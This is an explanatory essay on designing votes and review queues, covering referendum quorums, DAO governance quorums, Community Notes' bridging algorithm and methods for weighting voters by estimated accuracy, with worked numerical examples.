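*Quorum and Turnout in Referenda* (Herrera and Mattozzi, 2010) models a referendum in which one campaign supports a reform and another defends the status quo. Each decides how much to spend on getting its supporters to vote. Neither knows what share of people support the reform, and any share from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. In the paper's worked example, the quorum changes which side campaigns.

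| Participation quorum | Who campaigns | Expected turnout | Chance that the reform passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or below 16% | Both sides | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | Reformers only | 31% | 59% |
| 40% | Reformers only | 35% | 43% |
| Above 49% | Nobody | 0% | 0% |

Expected turnout is 50 percent without a quorum, but it drops to 35 percent when the rules require 40 percent. Herrera and Mattozzi call this the quorum paradox. Defenders of the status quo stop campaigning because they win if turnout falls short of the quorum, and reformers can't make up the difference alone.

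At a quorum of 40 percent, the reformers get about 70 percent of their supporters to the polls and nobody else votes, so the reform passes only if at least 57 percent of the public supports it. At a quorum of 25 percent, they get about 62 percent to the polls, and the reform passes with the support of only 41 percent of the public. A quorum can therefore help a minority pass a change as well as block one. To avoid the paradox, Herrera and Mattozzi advise setting the quorum below half of the turnout the designer hopes for. In the example, a designer who wants 40 percent turnout should set the quorum at about 12 percent.

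The model assumes that people vote only if a campaign mobilises them, which exaggerates the effect, but something similar happens in real referendums. From 1997, local property tax measures in Oregon needed a turnout of 50 percent. Herrera and Mattozzi cite a count of 1,117 measures, of which 141 failed because of this quorum. Half of those 141 would have passed if just enough extra people had voted against them to reach the quorum.

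In *Referendum design, quorum rules and turnout*, Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães (2010) studied referendums in European Union countries from 1970 to 2007 and estimated that participation quorums raised abstention by more than ten percentage points. A laboratory test is a useful check on this estimate because countries that use quorums may differ from the others in other ways. Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues put 216 students in groups of nine, assigned each student to support either change or the status quo, and paid students more when their side won. When the group was likely to lean slightly towards change, supporters of the status quo voted 46 percent of the time without a quorum, 25 percent with a participation quorum of four votes, and 43 percent with an approval quorum of three.

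In every scenario, the participation quorum made the side with fewer supporters more likely to win, by 4 to 11 percentage points, while the approval quorum helped the status quo by about 4 points. Herrera and Mattozzi expected approval quorums to cause the same problems as participation quorums, and an earlier experiment by Aguiar-Conraria's team found boycotts under both. In the newer experiment, everyone earned a small reward for voting, to represent a sense of civic duty, and the boycotts under the approval quorum disappeared. An approval quorum looks like the better choice for a community whose members vote partly out of habit or loyalty.

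A participation quorum also makes opposition hard to tell from indifference. In June 2025 Italy held five referendums on labour protections and citizenship that needed a turnout of more than half. The prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, went to a polling station to announce that she would not vote, and urged her supporters to boycott too. Turnout was about 30 percent, as Shelton (2025) reports in *Italy*, but that figure doesn't show how many of the absent 70 percent objected and how many didn't care. Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães (2010), in *How quorum rules distort referendum outcomes*, warn that quorums can also compromise the secrecy of the vote, because if opponents stay home, anyone who turns up is probably a supporter.

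### Turnout in token-based organisations

Decentralised autonomous organisations are online groups whose members vote with tokens they can buy and sell. They hold frequent votes and publish the results, so they offer plenty of data on quorums. Meneguzzo, Schifanella and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating DAO Sustainability and Longevity Through On-Chain Governance Metrics*, examined 50 of them and found low participation, with proposals concentrated among a small group. Many tokens can't be used to vote until their holders register them. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, found that in 32 of 36 organisations that require this, holders had registered fewer than half of the eligible tokens.

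The forum discussion *DVP-Quorum for ArbitrumDAO* compares quorums with the votes cast on recent proposals, using figures from around December 2025.

| Organisation | Quorum, in tokens | Votes that count towards it | Tokens voted on recent proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniswap | 40 million | For | 23–52 million |
| Lido | 50 million | For | 51–55 million |
| Arbitrum, constitutional changes | 217 million | For and abstain | 213–263 million |
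| ENS | 1 million | For and abstain | 1.3–1.6 million |
| Optimism | 25.6 million | All | 46–62 million |

One of Uniswap's last five proposals missed the quorum, as did several earlier Lido proposals. These quorums are only 0.5 to 5 percent of all tokens. Most of the organisations don't count votes against a proposal toward its quorum, so that opponents can vote without helping it reach that threshold. Counting abstentions lets people help a proposal reach its quorum without endorsing it.

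Arbitrum had set its quorum as a percentage of all tokens not excluded from voting, including many that nobody had registered to vote. As more tokens came into circulation, the quorum rose even if the number of active voters did not. In March 2026 members approved a new formula, set out in ArbitrumDAO's *[Constitutional] DVP Quorum & Proposal Cancellation* (2026):

quorum = min{maximum, max{α × delegated tokens, baseline}}

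Delegated tokens are those registered to vote, by their owner or by a representative. For constitutional changes, α is 0.5, the baseline is 150 million tokens and the maximum is 450 million. With about 349 million tokens delegated, the quorum is 174 million, compared with 219 million for the vote that adopted the formula. The quorum can't fall below the baseline, but one member objected that it now falls when people leave, whereas the old rule had at least pushed the organisation to recruit voters.

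A town could do the same by requiring yes votes from 40 percent of the residents who voted in the past three months, with a minimum of 50 yes votes. A fixed requirement of 400 yes votes would become harder to meet as initial enthusiasm faded, and eventually someone would be tempted to bypass it.

That happened at Abracadabra, a financial project whose quorum was 3 billion tokens although only about 1 billion existed. The people who could change the quorum were unreachable. Protos' *Abracadabra breaks its DAO to shut down protocol* recounts how, in October 2026, a proposal to close the project declared a new quorum of 300 million tokens, worth about $26,000. Two voters supplied 396 million, three quarters of them from a wallet labelled as the project's treasury. The voting site still showed the proposal as rejected. To prevent this, a community should decide in advance who can change the quorum,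 and vote on any change before holding a vote under the new quorum.

Supporters of a proposal can also exploit a fixed deadline. Opponents may stay away because the quorum looks out of reach, and supporters can then cast a block of yes votes in the last minute. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe two remedies in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026). Angle, Origin and Frax extend voting by two days if a proposal reaches its quorum late, and Lido accepts only votes against a proposal on the last day.

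### Queues with too few reviewers

Unlike a referendum, where everyone votes on a few proposals, a review queue relies on a few volunteers to judge thousands of items, so attention usually runs short. The backlog can get large. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that X published 8.3 percent of the Community Notes submitted between January 2021 and January 2025, after an average delay of 26 hours. By then, most of a post's eventual viewers had probably seen it. Meta's version publishes about 6 percent of notes.

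A backlog can also drive away contributors, since those whose notes never appear are less likely to keep writing. Truong and colleagues report that the share of authors still active six months after their first note fell from 63 percent in early 2023 to 44 percent in late 2024.

On Community Notes, a note effectively needs about ten ratings to be marked helpful and five to be marked unhelpful. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 54 percent of undecided notes in June 2026 had fewer than ten ratings. More ratings might settle some of these. The other 46 percent had enough ratings but lacked the required agreement between opposing groups. Among human-written notes that had a decision or at least ten ratings, about 10 percent were marked helpful and 9 percent unhelpful, leaving roughly four in five undecided.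 Extra reviewers alone would not clear the backlog.

People also withhold votes deliberately. Miller and colleagues point out that contributors may decline to rate notes they don't find helpful. An item that many people have opened but nobody has voted on is probably worse than one that nobody has seen. Recording views as well as votes makes it possible to tell the two apart.

A small community may lack qualified reviewers rather than time. Votic is a nearly extinct language of north-western Russia. In December 2025 its collection held 427 recordings by six speakers, according to Common Voice (2025), and volunteers had approved only 103. The remaining recordings come to about 13 minutes of audio. Two fluent listeners could review them in an afternoon, but the project has to find two. If it can find only one, accepting that person's vote alone is probably better than leaving most of the collection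 unusable. The test set needs more care because it has only seven recordings, so one false approval would spoil a seventh of it.

### What to do with an item that misses its quorum

Every queue has a default for items without enough votes, even if nobody chose it deliberately.

| Default | Error it invites | Where it can work |
|---|---|---|
| Expire | False rejection | Items that soon lose their value or are easy to propose again |
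| Stay pending | False rejection through delay; false approval if the item goes out of date | Items that don't age, such as recordings |
| Go to an expert | The expert's own errors, in either direction | A small number of items with high stakes |
| Pass by default | False approval | Low-risk items from trusted proposers that are easy to remove |

Whether items nobody reviews should expire or pass by default depends, like the approval threshold, on how bad a false approval is compared with a false rejection. Suppose 100 items reach their deadline without a vote, and 70 are good, as in the running example. Letting them all expire loses 70 good items, while passing them all admits 30 bad ones. Passing them therefore does less harm only if a false approval is less than 70/30, or about 2.3, times as bad as a false rejection. At the town's ratio of 20, passing them all would do as much harm as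 600 false rejections, compared with 70 for expiry.

Expiry keeps the queue short, but proposers can try again, sometimes by a different route. In September 2026 a proposal on the Cardano blockchain lapsed with 34.5 percent of the stake held by pool operators, who help run the network, when it needed 51 percent. DRepTalk's *Cerkoryn submits the 75 ada minimum pool fee cut on its own* reports that the proposal's supporters soon refiled one part of it in a form those operators don't vote on. Expiry also lets opponents defeat an item by not voting, which would only delay an item that stayed pending.

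An item that stays pending can go out of date. If the town's residents finish voting on the bus entry in June, some votes may be based on the March timetable. Administrators can ask early voters to confirm their votes after a few months, or restart the vote when the source changes.

Sending unresolved items to an expert works if there are few of them. If nine items in ten miss their quorum, the expert makes most of the decisions rather than the community. Something similar happened in Portugal, where parliament legalised abortion itself after turnout fell short in referendums in 1998 and 2007. Some token organisations have considered a subtler version, in which an official wallet votes "abstain" to complete the quorum for uncontroversial proposals. Whoever controls the wallet would then decide which proposals get a lower quorum.

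Passing items by default takes the least attention, because people need to vote only when they object. Lido and Frax use it for some decisions, and Johnson's simulated knowledge base uses it for most entries. Pahari and colleagues explain that only trusted people should be able to start such a vote, because an attacker could otherwise keep submitting harmful proposals until the community is too tired to check them. Limiting each person's open proposals would also help prevent this. Because some bad items will get through, this default suits a knowledge store far better than training data.

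### Sending votes where they can decide something

Suppose the town receives 300 proposals a week, requires five votes on each, and gets only 600 votes. If the software spreads the votes evenly, every item gets two and the town decides nothing. If residents pick items at random, about 16 items reach five votes. If the software finishes one item before starting the next, 120 items reach five. The rule that stops voting when either side leads by two takes an average of 2.9 votes per item, so the same 600 votes would settle about 207 items.

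A vote is most useful when it could decide an item. Under the town's preferred rule, which approves at a lead of three and rejects at a deficit of two, the next vote on an item with a lead of two settles it 78 percent of the time. The next vote settles an item one vote behind 58 percent of the time, and it cannot settle a tied item. The software should therefore favour items close to a decision, and among those the most important ones, such as entries on subjects residents ask about every day.

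Voters must not be able to work out this order, since it would reveal the tally. The software can hide the order by mixing items from different stages and also including items close to rejection.

Items that lose value quickly should usually be reviewed newest first. If a queue has a ten-day backlog, reviewing the oldest first makes every decision ten days late. Reviewing the newest first settles some items in time but leaves others unreviewed. X's software for drafting notes handles waiting posts this way, starting with those users most want a note on.

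Any order based on popularity or speed will leave some items unreviewed indefinitely, probably those that few people can judge, such as recordings in a rare accent. The town could reserve one vote in five for the items that have waited longest and send each item to residents who know the subject.

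## Weighting votes by trust

A designer can use differences in skill by sending an item to residents who know its subject, or by letting everyone vote and giving some votes more weight. When the town first weighted votes, weights of 2, 1 and 0.5 turned an approval of the bus entry into a rejection, but the town had chosen those numbers arbitrarily. For items with a right answer, a formula gives the best weights.

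### The best weights for independent voters

If a voter judges items correctly with probability *p*, the best weight for their vote is

w = ln(p / (1 − p))

This is the log-likelihood ratio used to calculate the required lead, but it now differs from person to person. Dietrich credits the result to Nitzan and Paroush (1982) and Shapley and Grofman (1984).

| Voter accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
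| 60% | 0.41 |
| 70% | 0.85 |
| 80% | 1.39 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 |

A voter who is right 90 percent of the time has a weight of 2.20, which is more than the combined weight of five voters who are right 60 percent of the time (2.03) but less than that of six (2.43). If that voter and the six others vote with equal weight, the majority is right about 79 percent of the time. With the best weights, the group is right just over 90 percent of the time, only slightly more often than its best member alone, because the other six can overrule that member only when they all agree.

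Weights help much less when voters are similarly accurate. If five people have accuracies of 70, 75, 80, 85 and 90 percent, a simple majority is right 94.6 percent of the time and the best weighted vote 95.1 percent. That gain of half a percentage point may not justify the work of keeping scores and the arguments about them.

In *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, Berend and Kontorovich (2013) list the usual premises that voters err independently and that both answers are equally likely beforehand. They consider only independence truly restrictive, because a designer can estimate from data how often each answer is right. The weighting formula also needs each voter's true accuracy, which a designer seldom knows.

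The formula gives a negative weight to anyone who is right less than half the time, so that their yes counts as a no. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights*, recommend ignoring such voters instead. A malicious voter who knew that the system reversed their votes could vote correctly and push the result the wrong way.

Weights can also undermine a quorum. With a cost ratio of 20 and 70 percent of proposals being good, the town should approve an entry once its weighted total passes 2.15. A resident with an accuracy of 90 percent has a weight of 2.20, so they could approve entries alone. That would be correct if the town were certain of that accuracy, but it has only an estimate, so it should count its quorum in people rather than weight.

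### Estimating a voter's accuracy

The most direct method is to give people items with known answers. *Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes an entry test from a hidden test, which mixes known items into ordinary work. Many people don't want to take an unpaid entry test, and a hidden test uses up votes on items that need no decision. Short tests are also imprecise. A voter with a true accuracy of 80 percent could easily get anywhere from 13 to 19 answers right out of 20, which would give a weight between 0.62 and 2.94.

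An easier method is to count how often a voter agrees with the final outcome, which requires no known answers. But the voter's own vote helps decide that outcome, which inflates the score. Suppose someone who flips a coin votes alongside two people who are each right 80 percent of the time. When the other two disagree, the coin-flipper's vote decides the majority, so it always matches the outcome. Overall, the coin-flipper agrees with the outcome 66 percent of the time. Scoring each person only against the other voters lowers this to 50 percent.

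Even then, errors in the outcomes distort the scores. If the outcomes and a voter are each right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the voter will match the outcomes only 82 percent of the time, and the voter's weight will fall from 2.20 to 1.52. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) examines a similar problem, in which imperfect judges estimate the competence of the experts who vote. If a judge is right 70 percent of the time, a voter who is right 90 percent of the time will appear to be right only 66 percent of the time.

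One can also estimate the voters' accuracy and the right answers together. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method for this with patient records, where the true answer may be unavailable. The method repeatedly estimates each person's accuracy from the current estimates of the answers, then uses those accuracies to improve the estimates of the answers.

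### Dawid and Skene's method on ten entries

Suppose three residents vote on ten entries and nobody knows which entries are true.

| Number of entries | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1 | No | Yes | Yes |

The calculation below uses a simplified version that Gao and Zhou (2013) describe in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*. It gives each voter a single accuracy and starts from even odds on each entry.

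1. Take the vote shares as first guesses. The five unanimous entries are true with probability 1, and the other five with probability 2/3.
2. Estimate each voter's accuracy from those probabilities. Ana is expected to be right on 5 × 1 + 4 × 2/3 + 1 × 1/3 = 8 of the ten entries, or 80 percent. Ben and Carla come out at 77 percent each.
3. Turn the accuracies into weights, 1.39 for Ana and 1.19 for each of the others, and recalculate every entry. On the last entry, Ben and Carla together outweigh Ana by 0.99, so the entry is true with probability 73 percent.
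4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until the numbers stop changing.

| Pass | Ana's accuracy | Ben's and Carla's accuracy | Probability that the last entry is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 77% | 73% |
| 2 | 84% | 76% | 67% |
| 4 | 87% | 75% | 58% |
| 7 | 90% | 74% | 49% |
| Final | 95% | 72% | 28% |

The method favors Ana's votes over Ben's and Carla's. Ben and Carla disagree with each other on four entries, but each disagrees with Ana on only three, so the best explanation for the votes is that she is the most reliable. Ten entries are far too few to trust this conclusion.

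Dawid and Skene's full method estimates separate error rates for good and bad items. In one test by Zheng and colleagues, people decided whether two descriptions referred to the same product, and the method raised accuracy from 89.7 percent with equal votes to 93.7 percent. Separate rates helped because people were much better at recognising different products than identical ones. One visible difference rules out a match, but confirming a match means checking every feature. On three other datasets, the gains were 2.7, 7.1 and 0 points.

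Other weighted methods did worse than equal votes on some of the same data. One scored 64.6 percent on the product descriptions. On a fifth dataset, where people gave numbers instead of choosing an answer, a plain average beat every weighted method in the comparison. A designer can't assume that a more elaborate method is more accurate.

Joint estimation is most useful when a few people know the answer and most are guessing. In a crowd that Gao and Zhou analyse, 100 perfect judges vote with 9,900 people who flip coins, and the simple majority is wrong about 16 percent of the time. With enough items, Dawid and Skene's method can identify the perfect judges, because they agree with one another far more often than they would by chance.

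### When estimated weights do worse than equal ones

A short record can be badly misleading. Someone who has voted three times and been right three times has a measured accuracy of 100 percent, and the formula gives them infinite weight. Berend and Kontorovich solve this by adding imaginary past votes to everyone's record:

w = ln((right answers + a) / (wrong answers + b))

If voters in the town are typically right 80 percent of the time, the town could set *a* to 8 and *b* to 2, which starts everyone with ten imaginary votes. A newcomer then has a weight of 1.39. Getting three out of three answers right raises the weight to only 1.70, and getting 19 out of 20 right raises it to 2.20, while getting 12 out of 20 right lowers it to 0.69.

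In simulations with five voters, Berend and Kontorovich compared weights calculated directly from voters' raw records with gentler weights equal to each voter's measured accuracy minus one half. The raw weights outperformed the gentler ones only once there were about 13 past answers per voter in one test and about 60 in another.

Bai and colleagues conclude, more reassuringly, that errors in estimated accuracy do little harm as long as they are unbiased. By their bound, if five independent voters have estimated accuracies of 80 percent and true accuracies within 5 points of that, knowing the true figures would improve the result by at most 2.8 points. The two findings are compatible because Bai and colleagues assume that people with an estimate of 80 percent average 80 percent, and this kind of assumption fails for people with perfect records after three votes. Adding suitable imaginary votes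 brings the estimates closer to meeting it.

Shared errors are a more serious problem, and longer records don't solve it. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) calls Dawid and Skene's model one of the most influential in crowdsourcing, and explains that it assumes voters err independently given the true answer. Suppose three residents with an accuracy of 80 percent all rely on the same website. Their votes add up to 4.16 and outweigh an independent resident's vote of 2.20. But the three votes contain only as much information as one, so they should have a combined weight of 1.39, and the independent resident should win.

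Joint estimation can make this worse by treating the agreement as evidence of skill. If Ben and Carla copied each other on every entry, the method would rate both as 100 percent accurate and score Ana by how often she agreed with them. The same would happen with two AI agents that run on one model and always give the same answer. For this reason, cq, the store of advice for coding agents, is designed to favour confirmations from separate organisations.

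A single score also fails when people know some subjects better than others. Gao and Zhou analyse two groups of voters whose members are right 80 percent of the time on their own subject and guess on the other. Suppose the town's queue has 1,000 entries about buses and 30 about clinics, and five residents know each subject. Across all entries, members of the bus group are right 79 percent of the time and members of the clinic group 51 percent, so their votes get weights of 1.33 and 0.04. On clinic entries, the five residents who are guessing outvote the five who know the subject, and the result is right only half the time. Equal weights would give the right result 84 percent of the time, and separate weights for each subject would do so 94 percent of the time.

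This would barely affect the overall accuracy figure, because clinics are only 3 percent of the entries. Separate scores for each subject fix the problem, but each score is then based on fewer votes, so the town should keep them only for subjects with enough votes and use equal weights elsewhere.

### Track record, money and expertise

Community Notes bases influence on track record. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, an undated guide, gives the rater score as

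(s − 10h) / t

Here *t* is the number of a contributor's valid ratings, and *s* is how many matched the note's final status. The penalty *h* is the number of notes the contributor rated helpful but other raters overwhelmingly marked as harassment or abuse. Someone with 40 matches in 50 valid ratings scores 0.80, or 0.60 if they also rated one such note helpful.

A rating is valid, meaning it counts towards the rater's score, only if the contributor made it before the note first received a status and within 48 hours of the note's creation. X publishes the ratings after 48 hours, so without these limits people could raise their scores by going back to old notes and copying the result. Late ratings still count towards the note's status.

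The score works as a cutoff rather than a graded weight. The system calculates each note's result twice, and the second time it includes only contributors who score at least 0.66 and have made at least ten ratings. Contributors who have written notes must also meet a standard for those notes. The guide describes these scores as a simple first approach, so the figures may have changed.

At Botto, an AI system that makes art, people who own more of the project's tokens can put more voting strength behind a choice. In *Botto*, Klingemann, Hudson and Epstein (2022) describe a weekly cycle in which a program writes random prompts, image models turn them into pictures, and a "taste model" selects 350 to show to token holders. The holders choose between pairs of pictures, and the winning picture goes to auction. By 2022, more than 5,000 people had taken part and Botto had sold 42 works for about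 $2.5 million.

The votes also train the taste model and influence later prompts, but with different weights. According to Botto's documentation, 500 people casting one vote each for a picture count for more in training than one person casting 2,000. Buying tokens can therefore help someone choose this week's winner, but gives them much less influence over what the system learns. Several formulas would have this effect. For example, taking the square root of each person's votes would give the 500 people a total of 500 and the single voter about 45. Quadratic voting, which some projects have tried for decisions about AI behaviour, limits the influence of concentrated votes in a related way.

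Log-odds weights don't apply to Botto because there is no correct picture, so its weights decide whose taste counts. Early on, the project used the proceeds of each sale to buy and destroy tokens, which rewarded holders for choosing pictures that would sell. For factual items, such as bus times, the case for weighting votes by money is weak, because owning more tokens doesn't make anyone more accurate.

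iNaturalist gives experts no extra weight, so a beetle specialist's identification counts as much as a beginner's. In *Recommendations on improving the AI algorithm?*, a thread on the site's forum, one user points out that some experts respond by opting out of community identification for their own records. This protects a correct label from being outvoted. It also removes the expert's record from the shared process, and the same user notes that, as far as they know, the site's vision model makes no use of the detailed comments about DNA or microscopy that such experts leave.

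Extra weight for credentials would keep more of these people in the vote, but somebody would have to check the credentials and decide which subjects they cover. A professor of botany may be no better than anyone else at identifying beetles. Letting experts earn weight on test items in their own subject avoids both problems.

### How scores based on agreement reward conformity

A voter who earns weight by agreeing with outcomes has a reason to vote for the outcome they expect. Suppose a reviewer believes that an entry is false but thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the others will approve it. A dishonest yes then has an 80 percent chance of increasing the reviewer's weight, compared with 20 percent for an honest no. Hiding the tally helps only a little, because people can often guess what others will think.

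The scores can also entrench an early majority when everyone votes honestly. Suppose seven of ten residents share a misconception about which bus stops close on holidays, and outvote the other three on 20 entries. With the imaginary votes described above, each of the seven now has a weight of 2.64. The three who were right would have negative weights, so the town ignores their votes. Later, three of the seven learn the truth. Six of the ten residents now vote correctly, but their total weight is only 7.9, compared with 10.6 for the four who are still wrong. The wrong answer wins again, and the four gain more weight.

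*A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) describes Dawid and Skene's approach as "a popularity contest for labels", since it measures reliability by agreement with peers. How much harm this does depends on how accurate the crowd is. If most people are right about most items, those who agree with them usually know more, and the reliability scores are informative.

iNaturalist's Identification Quality Experiment provides some evidence for this. The organisers counted a "win" when someone was first to suggest a name that the community later accepted, and a "fail" when the community rejected a person's suggestion. They then compared about 3,000 records with experts' identifications. A model fitted to the results put accuracy at 99 percent when a record's identifiers had 200 wins and no fails for that group of species, and at 62 percent when they had ten of each. With no history at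 all, the figure was 96 percent. Reputation based on agreement therefore did predict accuracy, although the organisers warned that identifications aren't independent and that the experts were sometimes wrong.

The same count can penalise the most useful people. A commenter on the experiment pointed out that an expert may get a fail for correcting the identification of a species that nearly everyone gets wrong. Such corrections are rare, so they barely affect an average across 3,000 records, but on those species a reputation system would give more weight to the people making the usual mistake.

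Community Notes reduces the problem by scoring raters against a status that usually requires agreement between people with different views, so voting with one's own side isn't enough to score well. Botto has a similar problem, because earlier votes determine which pictures the taste model shows, and people can't vote for pictures they never see. The system deliberately includes some pictures that differ from anything it has shown before.

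### Caps, decay and outside checks

A cap limits the damage when a score is wrong. Gao and Zhou keep each estimated accuracy a set distance from 0 and 100 percent, partly because an estimate that reaches either extreme gets stuck there. Keeping estimates between 10 and 90 percent would limit every weight to 2.20. In the example below, one voter has an estimated accuracy of 99 percent and four others have an accuracy of 70 percent.

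| Rule | Group accuracy if the top voter is really right 99% of the time | Group accuracy if the top voter is really right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 99.0% | 70.0% |
| Weights capped at 2.20 | 98.4% | 76.6% |
| Equal votes | 91.4% | 83.7% |

The cap loses 0.6 points if the estimate is right and gains 6.6 if it is wrong. Bai and colleagues also found in numerical examples that overrating a voter seems to do more harm than underrating one, which is another reason to cap high weights. Extreme weights aren't needed to get much of the benefit. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) finds that weights with upper and lower limits and random errors can still make up for incompetence in almost any group of voters.

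Decay makes old votes count for less. The town could multiply everyone's counts of right and wrong answers by 0.9 each month, which halves a vote's influence in about six and a half months. A resident who got 95 of 100 entries right has a weight of 2.69. After a year away, it falls to 2.32, and after three years to 1.57, close to a newcomer's 1.39. Decay is useful when the subject changes or an account may have changed hands. But it discards evidence, so the town should use slower decay for skills that last, such as recognising a language.

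Neither capping the weights nor letting them decay solves the conformity problem by itself. In the holiday bus stop example, a cap of 2.20 would leave the wrong side ahead by 8.8 to 6.6. Decay would gradually reduce the weights if voting stopped, but each new wrong outcome would restore them.

The town can address the problem directly by sending someone to the bus stops and scoring all ten residents against what that person finds. The three who were outvoted would gain weight, and the other seven would lose it. Reviewers would also have less reason to predict the majority if they knew their scores depended on such checks but didn't know which entries the town would check.

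Checks take a lot of work, so scores build up slowly. If one vote in ten is a hidden test, a resident who votes 20 times a week judges about 100 test items in a year. Until then, the imaginary votes should make up most of the score. The town can also count agreement with outcomes as weaker evidence, perhaps treating five agreements as one checked answer, as long as it removes those agreements from the score when an audit finds that the outcomes were wrong.

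The town can also use the checked items to test whether weighting is worthwhile. It should leave some of them out of everyone's scores, then count the votes on those items both with and without weights. If the weighted count isn't clearly more accurate, equal votes are better because they are easier to explain and voters have no score to protect.

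## Requiring agreement between groups that usually disagree

Trust weights can correct for differences in skill, but they don't help when one side of a dispute supplies most of the voters. They can even increase that side's advantage, because its members' votes match the outcome more often and so gain weight. A *bridging rule* approves an item only if people who usually disagree with each other support it. X uses such a rule for Community Notes, and Meta has adapted it. Polis, a website for public consultations, uses a simpler version to rank opinions.

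### Why the mix of voters matters

Suppose the town has built a cycle lane on the High Street, and someone proposes the entry "Buses have run faster since the cycle lane opened." The entry is either true or false, but people's feelings about the lane affect how they vote.

| Voters | Approve if the entry is true | Approve if the entry is false |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters of the lane | 90% | 80% |
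| Opponents of the lane | 60% | 10% |

If 80 supporters and 20 opponents vote on the entry and it is false, it gets 66 percent approval and passes by a clear majority. If 20 supporters and 80 opponents vote and it is true, it also gets 66 percent. No threshold on overall approval can separate these two cases, but the share of opponents who approve can, because it is 10 percent when the entry is false and 60 percent when it is true.

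The log-likelihood weights used earlier lead to the same conclusion. A yes from a supporter multiplies the odds that the entry is true by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and a yes from an opponent multiplies them by 0.6/0.1, or 6. Ten yes votes from supporters together multiply the odds by only 3.2, so one opponent's yes is stronger evidence than all ten.

Community Notes and Polis infer the sides in a dispute from how people have voted on other items. If the town instead asked voters which side they were on, some would refuse or lie, and the next dispute would have different sides.

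### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes began in 2021 as Birdwatch, when X was still called Twitter. At first a note needed 84 percent of its ratings to be "helpful", which a large enough majority from one side could supply. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the model that replaced this rule. It predicts how each rater will rate each note:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

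or, in symbols, r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

A "helpful" rating counts as 1 and a "not helpful" rating as 0. The terms are:

- **Overall mean (μ):** how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
- **Leniency (iᵤ):** how much more readily this rater does so than others.
- **Viewpoints (fᵤ and fₙ):** positions on a single scale, which can be positive or negative. If the rater and the note have the same sign, the product raises the predicted rating. If they have opposite signs, it lowers it.
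- **Helpfulness (iₙ):** the approval that the other terms leave unexplained. This is the note's score.

Nobody tells the program who is on the left or the right. It starts with rough values for every rater and note and adjusts them in small steps, a procedure called gradient descent, to make this total as small as possible:

Σ [(rᵤₙ − r̂ᵤₙ)² + 0.15(iᵤ² + iₙ² + μ²) + 0.03(fᵤ² + fₙ²)]

The sum includes only the ratings that people gave. The first part measures how far the predictions are from those ratings, and the rest penalises large values. In American data, the resulting scale has roughly matched the political left and right, because that division explained the most ratings.

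The program's penalty on helpfulness is five times its penalty on viewpoint. When either a note's helpfulness or a viewpoint shared with its raters could explain their approval, the program attributes most of the approval to shared viewpoint, because that carries the smaller penalty. Wojcik and colleagues chose the heavier penalty on helpfulness because they considered showing a bad note worse than missing a good one.

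A note gets helpful status if its helpfulness score is at least 0.40 and its viewpoint score is between −0.5 and 0.5. In the 2022 version, a helpfulness score of −0.08 or lower made a note "not helpful", and notes between the two helpfulness thresholds needed more ratings. The program ignores notes with fewer than five ratings. Its second calculation uses only ratings from people with a good track record, which excluded roughly half of all ratings in 2022.

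After adjusting for viewpoint, the model gives the remaining raters equal weight, whether they are careful or careless. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) proposes a version that also accounts for differences in rating quality.

### A note with more approving votes that loses

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the program has placed every rater at a viewpoint of either +1 or −1, and that the overall mean plus each rater's leniency is 0.2. The program still has to find only the two values for each note. There are three notes, with 12 ratings each.

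| | Note A | Note B | Note C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals from raters at +1 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 6 | 12 of 12 |
| Approvals from raters at −1 | 0 of 2 | 4 of 6 | No raters |
| Total approvals | 10 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Helpfulness | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Viewpoint | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| Result | Needs more ratings | Helpful | Needs more ratings |

Note B wins with the fewest approving votes. For note A, the model predicts a rating of 0.2 + 0.25 + 0.52 = 0.97 from raters at +1 and 0.2 + 0.25 − 0.52 = −0.07 from raters at −1. These are close to the actual ratings of 1 and 0, so differences in viewpoint explain most of the note's support.

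Note C has the lowest score even though every rater approved of it. Its raters all come from one side, so the ratings alone can't show whether they liked the note for its quality or its slant. The model penalizes helpfulness more heavily than viewpoint, so it gives viewpoint a value five times as large. If both penalties were 0.03, both values would be 0.39 and the note would almost pass. Replacing the 12 raters with 1,200 from the same side would leave its helpfulness at 0.13.

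Note A needs support from the other side. If four more raters at +1 approved it, its helpfulness would fall slightly, to 0.24. If four more raters at −1 approved it instead, its helpfulness would rise to 0.55 and its viewpoint would shrink to 0.18, so it would pass.

### Checks added to the basic test

Later versions of the official guide add several checks to this test. One of them uses the "incorrect" tag that raters can give a note. Community Notes (2025) compares the number of these tags with the number the model predicts for those raters. If raters who were unlikely to use the tag do so surprisingly often, the note has to reach a higher threshold, and a strong signal can block it altogether. The check matters because the basic score measures whether people found a note helpful, which isn't quite the same as finding it true.

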